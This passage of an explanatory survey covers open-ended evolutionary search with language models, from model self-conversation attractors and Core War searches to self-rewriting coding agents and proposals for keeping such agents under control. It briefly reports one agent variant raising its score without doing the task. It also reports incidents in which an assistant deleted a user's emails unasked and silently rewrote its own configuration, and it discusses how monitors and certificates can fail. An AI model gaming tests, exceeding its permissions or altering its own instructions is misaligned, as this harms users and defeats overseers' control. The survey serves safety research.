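Even without such training, a large enough search will produce dull tasks that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed tasks are worthwhile, and that the judge accepts 80% of the worthwhile tasks and 5% of the dull ones. It would accept 8 worthwhile tasks and about 50 dull ones, so only about 14% of the accepted tasks would be worth learning. If 100 of the proposals were worthwhile, the same judge would accept 80 worthwhile tasks and 45 dull ones, and the share worth learning would rise to 64%. The quality of the accepted tasks depends on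 the proposals as much as on the judge, and language models tend to propose similar tasks repeatedly.

The judge also can't detect when a task's program doesn't match its description. A task described as crossing a swaying bridge sounds interesting, but if the program rewards the agent for every moment it stays upright, the agent can stand still at the near end, like the walkers that froze in front of POET's obstacles. If the test for success has the same flaw, the archive will record that the agent has learned to cross bridges, and the next proposals will build on a skill it doesn't have. Picbreeder's users were less exposed to this error because they judged the pictures themselves instead of descriptions of them.

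## Language models as the source of variation

Most of the searches described so far create new candidates by random mutation. Random changes usually break a computer program, so researchers now often have a language model make the changes instead. Its changes are much more likely to work, but they reflect biases from its training, and a search that gets all its variation from one model can inherit those biases. These biases are easiest to see when a model runs with no task and nothing selects among its outputs.

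### Conversations without a task

In the Claude 4 system card (2025), the safety report released with the model, Anthropic describes 200 conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, each 30 turns long with no set topic. In 90–100% of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most conversations had reached spiritual themes, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank space representing silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

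Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and did not intentionally train the model for it. It depends partly on the copies having to continue the conversation. When they could stop at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but had not reached the emoji and silence. Giving the model a task or a role made the state less common, but in automated tests that did this, about 13% of conversations still reached it within 50 turns. In one of them, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the model went from planning a darknet to writing verses about emptiness.

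*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the company's later tests, covers seven Claude models, each with 200 conversations of 30 turns and several opening instructions. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%), and for Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (about 46%). The 35% for Opus 4 is far below the earlier figure, perhaps because the later tests counted only the main topic and varied the opening. Since the most common topic differs between models, it is probably a by-product of each model's training rather than something all language models share.

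Pairing different models does not reliably prevent repetition. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports 50 conversations between different models, each started from a different sentence and run for 25 turns. In 35 of them, the models began repeating, and each then kept reproducing the other's last message until the end.

A loop can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. If each reply strengthened some trait of the previous message by 5%, the trait would be about 4.3 times as strong after 30 replies (1.05³⁰). Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the conversations to games in which an AI image generator copies a picture, then copies the copy, and so on. These games usually end in monstrous caricatures of Black people. Compounding could plausibly explain the drift in both cases, but nobody has shown that it does.

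Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such end states in debates. Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The researchers turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They subtracted the average for the topic, which leaves mostly differences in style and approach. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages started close to those of other models and gradually moved to a region of their own. The same happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

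When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew its partners strongly towards its own region, and they adopted its habit of commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

Ko and Geiping's test of whether the regions are separate is weaker evidence than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points. All eight models they list score above 1, which they take as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups of points always equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't fall below 1. Two identical groups would score 2, and four of the eight models score below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated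 runs are better evidence for separate regions.

### Similar answers from different models

Models also repeat themselves across separate answers to the same request. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured how alike the answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, the answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word slogan when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

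For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired answers. But most of those pairs answer different requests, so they don't share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) proposed a more demanding comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceed 0.8.

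The original study found that 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

The best-known example in the original study is a plot of answers to "Write a metaphor about time". The answers appear to form two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the answers by content instead. Among 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a newer set of 15 models, the shares were 80.5% and 13.6%. The picture of two clusters was therefore wrong, but mostly because it understated how dominant the river is. Time is also a favourable example, since it was among the least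 varied of the 12 topics they tried. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the clusters only as visually prominent regions of the plot.)

A second measure is also ambiguous. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar, and found that about eight models had contributed to them. The number would be one if every model kept to its own style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

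Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that a language model had written most of them and didn't use the results. The evidence shows that models favour a few ideas, but not that their answers are less varied than those of the people they learned from.

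A different prompt can still bring out the model's rarer ideas. When prompted for a poet known for startling imagery, or told to avoid whatever most models would write, the model gave the most common idea in about 35% of the answers that could be classified, down from 48%. The effective number of ideas, a measure based on entropy, rose from about 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. A search with an archive also changes the prompt, because it keeps adding different earlier candidates to it.

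### A language model in place of mutation

In an evolutionary search, the language model replaces the usual step that alters a genome. The program picks a parent from the archive and prompts the model with the parent's text or source code, a description of the task, and an instruction to make a change that might improve the candidate. The model returns a new version, which the program tests and then keeps or discards by its usual rule.

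Such a search can collapse because the model keeps proposing the same few things, which leaves little variety to select from, or because the selection rule throws away most of the variety the model proposes.

An archive influences what the model proposes only indirectly. If a model proposes a design with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n proposals is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 proposals, this is about 63% for a design with a probability of one in 1,000 and about 1% for one in 100,000. An archive cannot keep a design that the model never proposes, but once a rare design is in the archive, it can appear in a prompt as a parent. The model will then propose variations on it that would otherwise have been very unlikely.

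An experimenter can find out which cause is at work by recording the proposals before selection and checking whether they are already alike. Another way is to change either the model or the selection rule while keeping the other fixed. Researchers have run experiments of both kinds with the programming game Core War.

### Programs that fight each other

In Core War, programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically with 8,000 cells. Each tries to make the others crash, for instance by writing a fatal instruction into a cell that an opponent is about to run. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify the warriors. Their search works in rounds:

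1. It starts with a single warrior.
2. In each round, it runs MAP-Elites to find a warrior that does well against all the earlier champions. The cells of the grid record how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much of the memory it uses.
3. The best warrior of the round becomes a champion and joins the opponents for the next round.

At every time step, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of fitness. The total for a battle equals the number of warriors. Suppose two warriors fight for 100 steps and one crashes halfway. Each earns 0.5 in the first half, and the survivor earns the remaining 1.0, so the final scores are 1.5 and 0.5. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating opponents early.

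Without evolution, the model wrote weak warriors for this game, which on average beat only 1.7% of human-written ones. Kumar and colleagues then ran a single round of search against each of 294 human warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of them, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%, because each had specialised in the opponent it evolved against.

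Champions became more general with more rounds. In 96 separate runs, each from a different starting warrior, they beat or tied with a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that they had not met in the search. Kumar and colleagues also found that the champions' behavior became more alike, because their fitness scores against each of these warriors varied less between runs as the rounds continued. Their source code, compared by embeddings, stayed as varied as before. The convergence in behavior was weak and visible only in the average over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

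Selection more likely caused the convergence. All 96 runs used the same language model, so its biases could have made them converge, but we would expect to see that effect in the code first. Runs with random mutation or another model would test this better.

The records also contain only results, not methods. Two warriors that beat every opponent by the same margin would have identical records even if one copied itself through the memory and the other bombarded it. As champions improve, their records are therefore likely to become more similar even if their methods do not. The champions were also converging on being hard to beat, which is not a trivial solution.

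Two changes to the selection rule made the search worse, even though the language model stayed the same. When Kumar and colleagues reduced the MAP-Elites grid to a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. When each champion had to face only its immediate predecessor, the search produced many cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Keeping ten past champions as opponents reduced the number of cycles by 77%. In both cases, keeping more past warriors made the search less prone to collapse.

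### Mixing model families

*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) kept the game and the search method but changed the source of variation. It ran four searches side by side, each with a different model: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After each round, each search sent its champion to the other three, where it became an opponent and could also fill an empty cell in the grid. For comparison, the study also ran four linked searches with the same model, and one longer search alone. All three set-ups made about 250 model calls per round. The table shows the final grid for each set-up, with the grids from linked searches merged.

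| Set-up | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, four models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among four different models widened the search, but splitting it among four copies of one model did not. Between 42% and 48% of champions that arrived from a different model landed in a cell the receiving search had not filled, compared with 9% to 35% of those from a copy of the same model. Much of the limit on coverage in this game therefore came from the tendencies of the individual models.

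The coverage figures are more trustworthy than the QD-scores. According to a caption in the paper, the searches with the same model had the highest final QD-score, but the table contradicts this. A warrior's fitness also depends on which opponents it faces, so the scores may not be comparable between set-ups. The results for single models are averages, so they don't show whether the mixture would beat four copies of the best model.

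Jiang and colleagues warned that combining models may add little variety because their training overlaps. The Core War result is compatible with this. Metaphors about time are common in every model's training data, whereas code for Core War is rare, so models may have learned different ways of writing it. If so, mixing model families will help most on unfamiliar tasks. So far the only evidence for this comes from Core War.

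Evolutionary search can also push a single model away from its usual outputs. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) left the model unchanged and evolved a block of about 32,000 numbers that goes in front of the prompt and steers what the model writes. On programming and creative writing tasks, they report 46.4% higher coverage than an earlier quality-diversity method that used a language model both to write candidates and to judge them.

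### An archive that grows without spreading out

Filling a grid is only one sign of variety, and different signs can give conflicting results. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) describes a search for recommendations, each consisting of an item and a written reason for choosing it. In one test, the task was to suggest acquisitions for Walt Disney from 6,332 American companies. At each step, the program picks a company that looks promising or differs from those already covered. A language model then writes a reason for buying it, with three earlier entries from the archive as examples. A second model compares the new entry with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the model judges the entry to be novel, the program adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the entry replaces its nearest neighbour only if it wins a direct comparison.

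Each run made 1,000 such attempts, starting from an archive of ten entries. The archive kept growing, but its diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between pairs of entries, changed little after about the first 100 attempts. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the second model accepts an entry if it differs from its neighbours in content, even if it lies in a region the archive already spans, so new entries fill in the region without extending it.

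This pattern is consistent with endless trivial variation but doesn't establish it. If 11 entries are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, the average distance between two of them is 0.40. With 101 evenly spaced entries, it is 0.34. Diversity by this measure has fallen, even though the archive has about nine times as many entries and far smaller gaps. A flat curve shows that the archive has stopped spreading outwards, but someone has to read the entries in between to find out whether they are worth having.

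The growth is also less open-ended than it seems. The same company can be worth buying for many reasons, and these reasons were meant to supply endless variety. Instead, the archives grew by adding new companies. The program gives a bonus to companies unlike those in the archive, so it rarely returned to one already there, and no final archive in the main experiments contained the same item twice. The list has thousands of companies, so an archive can keep growing this way for 1,000 attempts.

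One comparison shows the effect of the writing model. Ishida and colleagues tested a system that recommended research papers to a researcher who works on open-ended search. They ran it with and without the three examples in the prompt, choosing papers at random in both versions. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the writer, the final archive had 578 entries without the examples and 690 with them. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it had 468 entries without the examples and only 247 with them, although the average quality was higher with them. The rule for joining the archive was the same in every run, so the weaker model had probably stayed too close to the examples.

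The model that judges the entries also has systematic tendencies. Jiang and colleagues found that models' ratings of answers agree less with people's ratings when people disagree with one another or consider the answers about equally good. An archive of varied recommendations contains many such cases. On the one task where readers' own star ratings replaced the model's scores, the full method did no better on quality than its simpler versions, though it kept more entries.

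### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the searches above, the language model changes the candidates, but the program around it stays the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the search to that program. Its candidates are coding agents, each made up of a fixed language model and the code that runs it, including its instructions, tools and workflow. Changing that code is a programming task, so an agent can modify its own code, and an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

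The search starts from one simple agent and adds one new agent per iteration:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working offspring it already has.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes one new feature, and the parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
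4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

Under this rule, an agent with a score of 40% and four children would be picked about a third as often as one with a score of 30% and one child. The last step is a minimal criterion, but the first step reintroduces a score, so the method, like MAP-Elites, is only partly objective-free.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real Python projects, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, so all of the gain came from the code around it. For example, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and began to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Much of the gain carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which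 was not used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without the archive, so that each agent was a modification of the latest working one. This version did worse on both sets of problems because one bad change made all later improvements harder. The result supports keeping old versions, but it is a weak test of open-endedness because the version without an archive accepted every working change, good or bad. They did not report a stricter comparison in which a change is kept only if it raises the score.

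The history of the best SWE-bench agent suggests where a search that accepts only improvements might fail. Two of the agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Such a search would have discarded both, though it might have found another route. In a second comparison, the starting agent made all the modifications, so the agent doing the modifying never improved. Progress was good at first and then slowed.

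One variant in the project raised its score without doing the task.

Newer systems have far exceeded the 2025 scores. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. Better language models account for part of the difference, since that agent's score before it evolved was already higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score.

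The successors mostly change how the search uses its archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the original Gödel machine, evaluates an agent by all its descendants, so an agent with a poor score can remain a favoured parent if its offspring do well. Earlier systems showed an agent one of its own failures to guide each modification. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it several of its attempts at different problems, or another agent's attempt at the same problem.

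Yan and colleagues observed that an archive can contain abilities that no single agent has. In one run of an earlier method, the share of problems solved by at least one agent was 15 percentage points higher than the share solved by the best agent. Yan and colleagues' method therefore compares all the agents' attempts at a problem before deciding what to change. In one case, ten of the 17 agents that had tried a problem submitted nothing, which led to a new check that an agent had produced a solution before it finished. With the same models and starting agent, the method beat the earlier one by 3.2 points on SWE-bench and 5.9 on Polyglot.

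The gap of 15 points may overstate how much the agents differ. Language models give different answers on different tries, so some agents solve a problem by luck. If 17 identical agents each had a 20% chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁷). An archive of identical agents could therefore also show a large gap. Testing each agent several times on each problem would separate real differences between agents from luck, as retesting does for the champions of a MAP-Elites grid.

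In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot change how the archive works or how the search picks parents. Other systems have begun to remove such limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can modify the procedure they use to make modifications. If agents could also edit the archive's rules, they might delete low-scoring versions to save computing time and so lose the ancestors of later improvements.

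## What the evidence means for controlling capable agents

People who worry about advanced AI often imagine a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal to a disastrous extreme. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent agent that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal mentions nothing else. Objective-free search might seem to avoid this danger, by a simple argument:

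1. The harm comes from optimising a fixed target too hard.
2. Objective-free search has no fixed target.
3. It therefore has nothing to over-optimise.

### Selection without a target

The argument starts from a real problem, which Sims's toppling creatures show on a small scale. But search without a fixed target still optimises, because every method except random drift selects candidates by some criterion, and that criterion can be over-optimised too.

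Novelty search comes closest to justifying the hope that open-ended search avoids collapse into trivial solutions. Its archive of past behaviours reduces the reward for repeating a trick, so a single exploit can't easily take over the search when the behaviour space is bounded. This protection fails when agents can find trivial novelty endlessly, as when robots drove out of the maze or curious agents were given a television.

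Selection for survival alone is the clearest example of search collapsing without a fixed objective. Spiegelman's RNA had no target, yet it lost its genes and became extremely good at being copied. If people selected capable agents only for persistence, they would presumably get agents that persist well, whatever else those agents did. This is an inference, since the experiments used molecules and short programs.

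A search can over-optimise a judge's approval too, most easily if the model that proposes candidates learns from the verdicts, which OMNI-EPIC avoids.

The argument also leaves out the agents' own goals, which can arise even when the search has no fixed objective. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish the ideal objective, the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, including that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentives are what the program actually rewards. The agent incentives are whatever the resulting agents come to pursue, if those agents can learn. For example, natural selection favored survival and reproduction, and humans ended up with hunger, which now leads many of them to overeat.

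In a directed search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct measure of what the designer wants, such as a classifier's accuracy, whereas in an open-ended search it is a guess about which pressures will eventually produce what the designer wants. Dropping the fixed objective removes the risk of specifying it badly, but it also leaves the designer's goal unspecified, which Ecoffet and colleagues suggest may make safety harder.

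They also offer a more hopeful reading of evolution. Humans can question their desires, use contraception and care about justice, and much of what people value comes from no longer serving evolution's incentives. Perhaps artificial agents could outgrow their own incentives in the same way. But human evolution is a single case, and the humans who judge it a success are its products. A designer who wanted as many offspring as possible would regard contraception as a loss of control.

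### Whether unpredictable means uncontrollable

A second argument holds that people cannot control a system that must keep surprising them. It draws on a definition by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that produces a series of outputs and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

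- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later output T′ that is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: seeing more outputs always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Requiring both novelty and learnability should exclude noise. A television that shows only static stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of static. One that keeps jumping to arbitrary channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

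However, a system can meet the conditions in this definition and still produce only trivial variation. Take a light that is either on (1) or off (0) and has a 10% chance of switching at each step. An observer who knows this and has just looked at the light has an expected squared error of 0.09 for the next step and about 0.15 for the one after, rising towards 0.25. States further ahead are always harder to predict, and a more recent look always helps, so the light counts as open-ended. The definition allows this because Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features matter, through the choice of error measure.

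The light also shows that unpredictable outputs can be controlled by limiting what they can do. Nobody can predict whether the light will be on in an hour, but it can only be on or off, and neither state hurts anyone. The same kind of control applies to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which Hughes and colleagues give as an example of a narrow open-ended system. Its moves surprised experts, but it could only place stones on a board.

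Prediction also gets easier as an output approaches. For the light, the error is 0.09 one step ahead and nearly three times as large far ahead. Someone who checks each output before it takes effect needs only a short-range forecast. Checking works less well if outputs arrive faster than people can review them, or if one mistake can do great damage.

The argument from unpredictability is therefore strongest for systems whose outputs can do almost anything, such as computer programs or scientific discoveries. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents built on language models in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They call an output acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows at the time, is below some threshold. The expected harm of a later, more novel output may exceed that threshold, so a safety certificate can become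 invalid.

An open-ended system can become dangerous, but novelty alone doesn't make it so, since the light stays harmless forever. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human values. A definition therefore can't settle whether a particular system will become dangerous, which depends on the system itself.

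They also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people at least some basis for predicting behaviour. The difference is one of degree, because a fixed reward can still produce unexpected behaviour. For example, Sims knew exactly what his formula rewarded but did not expect his creatures to fall over.

Real systems also eventually stop surprising people. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month because the tasks and the size of its network were limited. A stagnated search is easy to predict, so the argument from unpredictability applies mainly to searches that avoid stagnation, and avoiding this kind of collapse therefore makes control harder.

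Hughes and colleagues point out that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from its outputs. This is true by definition, but it offers no protection, because the system can keep running.

### The price of control

Ecoffet and colleagues ask how much creativity people would lose by controlling an open-ended search. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. The first takes serious risks because its scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a weapon. The second probably makes little progress because a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another.

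Evidence from nature is mixed on whether people can control what evolution produces. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and foxes became tame after only 30 generations of selection. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. The difference may be that the breeders chose the parents of every generation, whereas nobody controlled the toads after their release.

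In experiments with search algorithms, tighter control didn't always reduce creativity. A rising pass mark hurt novelty search in deceptive mazes, but when Dharna and colleagues removed the limits on difficulty from their variant of POET, the levels became more alike. A constraint that removes hopeless and trivial candidates can leave more room for interesting ones. None of these limits was about safety, though, and a safety rule might exclude stepping stones that a difficulty limit would keep.

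Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant whose users can add new skills. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. The vulnerabilities could reflect such a trade-off, but they could also come from ordinary careless software development. A system that wastes most of its effort on trivial variations could presumably improve speed, novelty and safety at once.

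Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that could test how steerable these searches are. One is to stop a run partway, continue it as several copies with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies drift apart. If they end up in similar places, people can predict the general outcome, though not necessarily the details. Champions in Core War slowly converged, which weakly suggests this kind of predictability. Another experiment is to train a controller that receives an exact description of the desired result and chooses the search's incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues ran neither experiment and offer few confident recommendations.

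### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues argue that developers should work out how to keep open-ended agents safe before deploying them widely. They first made this argument in 2025 and revised it for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They say that safety tests usually assume a system will stay roughly as it was during testing, but open-ended agents keep changing, so the results go out of date. They also say that agents with some of the same properties are already in use and have caused trouble.

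The reported trouble came from OpenClaw. In one incident, the agent shortened its record of a long session and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These incidents support the claim that test results can go out of date. They are weak evidence about open-endedness, because OpenClaw was doing tasks for its users and nothing rewarded it for novelty.

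The safeguards that Sheth and colleagues propose are research directions without experiments:

- Oversight would use cheap automatic monitors for every output and pass doubtful cases to people or stronger models. Some overseers might evolve along with the system.
- Constraints would keep exploration close to behaviour that people already consider safe, limit how much each output can differ from the last, and forbid some actions outright.
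- Alignment training would continue as the agent changes.
- Safety evaluation would also continue, with tests that change along with the agent and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

Evolving overseers alongside a system is a form of coevolution, so results from objective-free search suggest that it could suffer disengagement if every overseer catches every problem or none catches any.

Exploration can be kept close to safe behaviour, but if the safe region is fixed, the search eventually fills it, as in any bounded space. If the region instead grows around each newly accepted behaviour, the search can move far from where it started. With a limit of one unit per step, it can be 100 units away after 100 steps. The limit gives people time to check each step, but it doesn't determine where the search ends up.

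Sheth and colleagues also answer three opposing views. The first is that groups of agents will develop cooperative behaviour on their own. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last outside it. The second is that open-ended search is valuable for finding weaknesses in AI models. They accept this but say the search itself still needs a safety analysis. The third is that constraints will either fail or hold back valuable work. They reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that finding risks early protects the benefits. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or medicine, a milder position than their title suggests.

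Advocates of open-ended AI accept some of this. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem". The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of the position paper's authors is based, summarizes the paper in *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* and also calls for safety research to advance alongside capabilities.

Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic that safety and usefulness go together. They treat human understanding and guidance as minimum requirements, because a system is of little use if nobody understands its discoveries or if it keeps producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. This is persuasive for people who want knowledge, but someone who only wants faster code can use the result without understanding it. They also acknowledge that directing a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. They expect that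 some failures can't be foreseen but can be solved once they occur, which is reassuring only for failures that people can recover from.

### Six points of control

Even without a fixed objective, people shape the search by choosing the descriptor, the minimal criterion, the judge, the rule for joining the archive, the test environment and the computing budget.

The descriptor determines which differences the search explores. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a benchmark in which MAP-Elites must fill a list of wanted cells without ever finding a high-scoring solution for an unwanted cell. This is hard because the program has to test a candidate to find out which cell it belongs in. A descriptor can therefore help stop a dangerous candidate from breeding, but only after the candidate has run once. It also doesn't limit anything it doesn't record, as the robot that walked on its elbows showed.

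Sheth and colleagues suggest building safety conditions into minimal criterion coevolution, in which only candidates that meet a minimal criterion can have offspring. The criterion creates no pressure to be safer than it requires, and it can have a trivial solution. For instance, a robot that never moves satisfies a rule that robots must never crash.

A judge can assess qualities that nobody knows how to put into a formula. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model on human preferences and using it to guide the search. The model's mistakes then affect which candidates are selected. If the same language model also proposes the candidates, it may overlook the same flaws in both roles.

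The rule for joining the archive determines what later candidates can build on. A strict rule may discard candidates that could have led to better ones, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine accepts low-scoring agents as long as they work. A loose rule lets in mistakes, which can produce descendants before anyone finds them. Even a rule based on high scores can fill an archive with errors, as happens when MAP-Elites keeps candidates that scored well by luck. A record of ancestry would at least let people remove a bad entry together with its descendants.

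The test environment limits what a candidate can do while its behaviour is still unknown. Most of the other controls need a test result before they can act, so they depend on it. The test environment fails when a candidate behaves differently in use than it did in the test, as some of Avida's digital organisms did. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an easy check for simulated robots, which is to run POET's walkers in a second simulator with different physical constants or a more realistic physics engine. This can reveal gaits that depend on the details of one simulator, but the second simulator will also differ from the real world.

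A computing budget limits the number of candidates, which makes both dangerous and useful rare candidates less likely to appear. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing objects into bins. A budget also does not limit what a single candidate can do, so the same budget becomes riskier as the underlying models improve.

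### Certificates for self-changes

One proposal strengthens the rule for accepting changes. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that a change is an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces that proof with a statistical certificate, which requires strong enough evidence of improvement from test results.

An ordinary statistical test is not enough, because a self-changing agent may try thousands of changes. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Wu and colleagues therefore set one limit on the risk of error for the whole series and give each change a share of it. This creates a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and doing more testing.

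Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a coding agent around this idea. The language model stays fixed. The agent can change only how it chooses among a few strategy instructions and the code around the model. To judge a change to that code, the program runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the new one only if

(lower bound on the average gain) − ε · W ≥ −tolerance

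Here W measures how far the change shifted the distribution of rewards, and ε is an assumed sensitivity to such shifts. The lower bound stays valid however often the program looks at the results. The k-th test may use up this much of the total error budget δ₀:

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 · k · (ln(k + 1))²)

With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets about 3.1%, the tenth 0.026% and the hundredth 0.0007%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run. Later changes therefore need much stronger evidence, and the gate may end up rejecting every change. Sengupta accepts that the gate guarantees safety but not progress. A strict gate can therefore prevent one kind of collapse but leave the agent stagnant, which is another kind.

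In the one run that used this gate alone, it accepted no changes. Sengupta then left it out of the main experiment because it was slow. GPT-5.5 solved 29 of 52 programming problems with all the algorithms off and 34 with eight others on, so that gain is not evidence for the gate. It may not be evidence for the other algorithms either. Because the gate accepted nothing, the gate-only run had effectively the same set-up as the run with everything off, yet it solved 36 problems. That difference of seven is due to chance alone, and it is larger than the reported gain of five.

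The theory also has gaps. The published proofs behind the design assume that the learner doesn't affect the data or the tests, but a self-changing agent affects both. One part of the system learns preferences partly from the agent's own results and uses a fixed reference to keep them from drifting. Sengupta writes that whether this process settles without collapse is "a conjecture, not a result we prove". No theorem shows that the system's archive of reusable code will settle on anything meaningful either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) is one example of ongoing work on such guarantees.

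Even a valid certificate covers only what the tests measure, so a change that raises the test score but does harm elsewhere can still receive one.

### Experiments on agents that change themselves

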